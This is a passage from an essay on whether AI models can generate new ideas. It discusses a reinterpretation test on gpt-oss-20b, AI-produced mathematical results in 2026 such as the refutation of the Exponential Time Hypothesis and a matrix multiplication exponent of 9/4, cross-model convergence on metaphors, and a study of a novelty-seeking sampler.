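De Bernardis assumes that the filter removed the Sun-centred theory and infers that the models recombined patterns from the remaining text. The table gives some reason to doubt this inference. If the idea came from recombining old astronomy, the model trained on old astronomy should have produced it more often, but it did so less often. Stray references to the theory in the general text, which included fairly recent books, are a simpler explanation. A filter aimed at modern astronomy might also leave in ancient discussions of a moving Earth, such as Ptolemy's argument against it and Aristotle's report that the Pythagoreans believed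 in it.

About 94% of the output was only partly coherent. One continuation contained the statement that "the whole earth moves on its axis", followed by remarks about a fixed sphere. The statement is true, but the surrounding text contains no support for it and no consequences drawn from it. Copernicus's achievement was to work out the planets' motions on that assumption.

### Recognising a reinterpretation

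A model trained on the history of science may still be unable to judge new theories like those in it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested this with reinterpretations, which keep a theory's predictions but remove something that no measurement can detect. For example, Hendrik Lorentz explained the behaviour of fast-moving bodies in 1904 using an aether that nobody could detect, and Einstein's 1905 theory made the same predictions without it.

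The experimenters gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, five pairs of candidates and asked which in each pair was the reinterpretation. Three pairs came from the history of physics and two were constructed for the test. They presented each pair 12 times with the real names, 12 times with every name replaced, and 12 times with the names replaced and the statistics left out. Guessing would score 50%.

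| Pair | Named | Renamed | Renamed, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy and grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity and Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals and twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed pairs | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All pairs | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The paper concludes that, on these pairs, the model behaved as though it were recalling the answers rather than judging the theories. It explains the exception by pointing to the formula (1 − v²)^(−1/2), which anyone who has read about relativity will recognise whatever the variables are called.

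Recall can't be the whole explanation, though, because names also helped on the two constructed pairs, whose answers were not in any history book. Familiar names may make a description easier to follow. The average of 48% also misleadingly suggests pure guessing. On the renamed constructed pairs, the model was right in only 6 of 24 trials, which would happen about 1% of the time if it guessed independently on each one. It seems to have relied on some misleading feature of the descriptions. The test is a reason to be cautious about using famous discoveries as evidence of scientific judgment, but with only five pairs and one fairly small model, it is only weak evidence of what the strongest models can do.

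The same paper surveyed 14 automated discovery systems, from a 1981 program that rediscovered physical laws to recent systems based on language models. None had a published method for replacing a theory that already fits the data with a simpler one that fits equally well, as Einstein did with Lorentz's theory.

### Open problems in mathematics

Leaked answers are much less of a concern with open mathematical problems, because no training text contains a solution that nobody has found. In *When you do the math, humans still rule* (Harvard Gazette, February 2026), the mathematician Lauren Williams said that AI was "not so good at making a creative leap" to problems far from those already solved, but this assessment was soon out of date.

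On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the problems and settled special cases of another 27%. The results covered 90 of the 500 most important open problems in an AI-generated ranking, and 42% came with complete proofs in Lean.

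OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on roughly 9% of them. In most cases it received a single prompt, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. The prompt told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was "open". This instruction is sensible because most text about a famous open problem explains that nobody has solved it, and a model that predicted such text would do the same. Each solution took about three hours of computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between one and 20 million tokens.

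In July 2026, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Fable model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that polynomial functions of a certain type always have polynomial inverses. One possible explanation for this success is that a computer can find counterexamples by trying enormous numbers of cases. *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, in The Week, reports that the mathematician Andrew Blumberg was unimpressed, saying that there are a great many polynomials and that machines can check them more easily than people can.

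However, Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. One of them was the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and internal Claude models proved in November.

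Whether a result is a proof or a counterexample is also a rough guide to how much thought it needed. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. The conjecture concerns what happens as n grows without limit, so the model had to construct an infinite family of arrangements, rather than a single one, and prove how many unit distances each contains.

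### Two results that experts did not expect

The strongest test of whether a model is limited to its training text is whether it can produce a true statement that contradicts most of that text on the subject. In October and November 2026, AI systems proved two such statements in theoretical computer science, and Lean has checked both proofs.

One concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true together. Each condition mentions at most three variables, as in "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". With n variables, trying every combination of true and false takes about 2^n steps. Cleverer methods reduce the exponent, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis said that it must always remain at least some fixed fraction of n. In symbols, there is a constant c greater than zero such that no algorithm can solve every case in fewer than about

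2^(c × n)

steps. An algorithm that needed 2^√n steps, for example, would refute the hypothesis. With 10,000 variables, √n is 100, while even a tenth of n is 1,000.

Most computer scientists believed the exponential time hypothesis, and hundreds of studies relied on it. On 26 October OpenAI released an AI-generated algorithm that is fast enough to refute it. UA.News reports in *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* that the algorithm also counts all the combinations that satisfy the conditions, and needs only modest memory. The Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker limit on the running time than the paper does, but Root.cz notes in *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* that this limit is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic announced a refutation by its own AI the same day.

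Ryan Williams of MIT had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, and he told AFP that he felt vindicated, in an interview that The Standard published as *Shock, vindication, regret*. A model could have picked up his doubts from its training text, but not the algorithm.

The other result concerns multiplying square matrices, which are tables of numbers with n rows and n columns. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix lowers the exponent from 3 to the base-2 logarithm of 7, or about 2.81. By 2026, further work had lowered it to about 2.37. The exponent can't go below 2, because the answer contains n² numbers, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

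OpenAI's October release lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication to 2.25. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the advance to Bob Beamon's record-breaking long jump. In November, another AI-generated proof established that no method can lower the exponent further, so it is exactly 9/4 (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). For tables with 10,000 rows, n^2.25 is a third of n^2.37, although the new method isn't faster in practice.

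The November result is especially hard to explain as a product of fast trial and error. It rules out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, and testing methods one by one could not establish that. It also contradicts what a model's training text would have suggested about the likely answer, so a system that judged arguments by whether their conclusions sounded right would have rejected this one.

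### New concepts or familiar ones

A proof can reach an unexpected conclusion by familiar means, so these results do not settle whether models can form new concepts. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects mathematicians' first responses to the October release. One example comes from Roman Sauer, whose favourite trick is to replace a manifold (a curved space) with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He and Sabine Braun had used it in a paper on curvature, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work in another. Sauer found the trick and both papers in the model's solutions to two problems that, in his view, "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions deeply creative.

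In Boden's terms, this is combinational creativity, since the model applied a known technique where nobody had thought to use it. Sauer doesn't consider this second-rate, noting that mathematicians are said to have only a few tricks that they reuse. If so, a model that can apply everyone's tricks has an advantage over any single mathematician.

Mathematicians built on the proof about unit distances within a week, adapting its central technique to disprove another major conjecture, as The Decoder reports in *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Mathematicians quoted in Alberto's *The Month AI Conquered Math* credited the model with original ideas. It is hard to say whether they mean a new concept or an ingenious use of old ones, as it is with most praise for human proofs.

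DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object that solving a problem is worth little without human understanding. With Alan Perlis, they argued in 1979 that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising, simplifying and applying it elsewhere. They say a flood of unreadable proofs uses up the attention this process needs and leaves only "dead logical artifacts". They are right that attention is scarce, and a proof that nobody can follow contributes less than one that people can use. But the unit-distance technique went through much of this social process in a week. Simpler proofs of the October refutation also appeared within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

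Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, has a related regret, because a person who solves a problem can also explain the thinking behind the solution, and he considers that thinking often more valuable than the solution. For most of the October results, OpenAI released neither the prompts nor any account of the model's attempts. Leech and colleagues found both for only ten results. A finished proof rarely shows how its author came to think of it, so outsiders can judge what the model produced much better than how the model found it.

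People also chose the problems. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, notes that mathematicians first have to decide which conjectures are good. Models may come to do such work themselves, but the results of 2026 mostly concern questions that somebody had already asked, often yes-or-no questions. These results refute the claim that models can't go beyond what their training text contains. Zahavy's claim that models can't choose new axioms for physics is harder to test this way, because the axioms of a mathematical problem are fixed in advance.

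### The same answers to open questions

Models look much less inventive when people ask them for something with no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and collected 50 answers from each. Nearly all the answers described time as a river or, less often, as a weaver. The team sampled the answers at random, with settings that normally encourage variety, but models from different companies still converged on similar ideas and sometimes on the same phrases.

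Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett (2026) found the same pattern with standard creativity tests, such as thinking of unusual uses for an everyday object. The models' individual answers were about as original as people's, but answers from different models resembled one another much more than answers from different people did.

A shared origin is one plausible cause of this narrow range. Levine and colleagues point out that nearly all modern models learned from the web, either directly or from the output of other models that did. They hope historical models will help separate what is true of language models in general from what is true of models trained on the web. Training on human preferences may also narrow the range if it rewards the answers that most people find acceptable.

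### Changing the sampler

If the trouble were only that models pick likely words, a sampler that preferred less likely ones should produce new ideas. Ono Filho (2026), in *Interrupting the Loop*, built such a sampler. It first discards any token with less than 5% of the top token's probability, to keep the text coherent. Where the model is undecided between several continuations, it then scores each remaining token by

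score = ln P(token) + λ × z

Here z measures how far the token's vector lies from those of the recent text, in standard deviations above or below the average candidate. With λ at 1, an extra standard deviation of distance multiplies a token's likelihood relative to the others by *e*, or about 2.7. With λ at 2, the factor is about 7.4.

Ono Filho used OLMo-2-13B, whose training data is public, and checked which sequences in its output appeared anywhere in that data. He drew 15 texts at each setting.

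| Setting | New four-item sequences | Texts that copied eight or more words in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 21.5% | 80% |
| λ = 1 | 36.0% | 20% |
| λ = 2 | 45.5% | 20% |

With the new sampler, the wording became about twice as new, but Ono Filho detected no effect on the ideas. In one test, two AI judges rated how unexpected passages of fiction were on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 2.97 with the sampler and 3.48 without it, and the uncertainty was large enough to hide an effect of half a point in either direction. He therefore calls this a null result at the resolution of his test, not proof that the sampler has no effect.

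The other test used a checker instead of judges to score programs for online bin packing. In this task, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin immediately while using as few bins as possible. A standard rule called best fit chooses the fullest bin that still has room for the item. Models wrote thousands of programs, but with either sampler they kept rediscovering best fit and never beat it on new sets of items.

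This result fits the distinction between strings and ideas, because a sampler can avoid the common phrasings of best fit and still express that idea. Making familiar words less likely doesn't favour any particular unfamiliar idea, let alone a good one. Unusual prompts were no more successful than unusual tokens. Ono Filho found almost no correlation between how improbable a prompt was and how new an AI judge rated the resulting idea.

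Interrupting the model did change the content. When he inserted the start of a new sentence, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name," every few hundred tokens, ratings for surprise were 1.2 to 1.4 points higher than for a version that only discouraged repetition. In the bin-packing task, hints at a new approach raised the number of different working programs per run from 1.8 to 5.1, or to 6.6 if the model also no longer had access to its earlier text. The best program was still no better than the best-fit rule on average.

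When Ono Filho rotated through the same four opening sentences, the model often copied long passages it had earlier written after the same sentence. An AI judge that was given only the previous 600 tokens did not detect the copying and gave these passages high marks for surprise and for connecting distant ideas. A search that kept the passages this judge scored highest would have selected repetition rather than original text.

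### Why both findings can be true

Suppose a model answers a question with one of two obvious answers, which have probabilities of 60% and 30%, or one of 100 unusual but good answers, which have a probability of 0.1% each. Ninety per cent of people who ask once will see one of the obvious answers, and any two of these people will get the same answer about 45% of the time (0.6² + 0.3²). But somebody who draws 1,000 samples can expect to find about 63 of the 100 unusual answers, since each has a 63% chance of appearing at least once.

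The model in this example repeats itself but can also produce dozens of good ideas. Which of these an observer notices depends on how many samples they draw and whether they can recognise the good ones. Studies of open-ended writing mostly measure what a model gives to people who ask once, whereas mathematicians count a problem as solved when one proof is correct, however many attempts failed. OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems refuted the same hypothesis on the same day. Mathematicians don't mind such overlap, but it would count against the systems if they were being judged on the originality of their metaphors.

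In a question quoted by Alberto, the writer Kirwin Hampshire imagines the Library of Babel with a mechanism that separates the masterpieces from the random strings. The proof checker Lean does part of this for mathematics, although it doesn't distinguish important theorems from dull ones. No comparable mechanism exists for metaphors about time, and an AI judge that rewards copying is a poor substitute.

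But drawing many samples and discarding the failures can't fully explain the mathematical results. Most of the October solutions came from a single prompt, and no realistic number of short answers would have included a proof that matrix multiplication can't be done faster. Much of the search must have taken place inside long chains of reasoning, where the model could try an approach, find the mistake and try another. Judging by the summaries OpenAI released, checking seems to have taken up a large part of the effort. Reward training encourages this way of working in mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Writing poetry can also involve trying and discarding many metaphors, but models have had much less training in judging which to keep.

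A checker can't help if the model never proposes the right candidate. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports an experiment in which a model suggested terms that might explain a pattern in data. The hidden term was sin 3x. When the experimenters supplied it, their test matched it to 97% of the pattern. The model suggested sin πx, sin 2πx and sin 3.7x, but never sin 3x. Each set of suggestions contained only eight terms, so a longer search might have found it.

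In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which pairs a language model with a program that scores its suggestions, found rules that beat best fit on the same kind of bin-packing problem. It kept the best programs, showed them to the model and asked for improvements, making far more attempts than Ono Filho did. A language model could therefore produce better rules, but finding them required generating and testing a very large number of worse ones.
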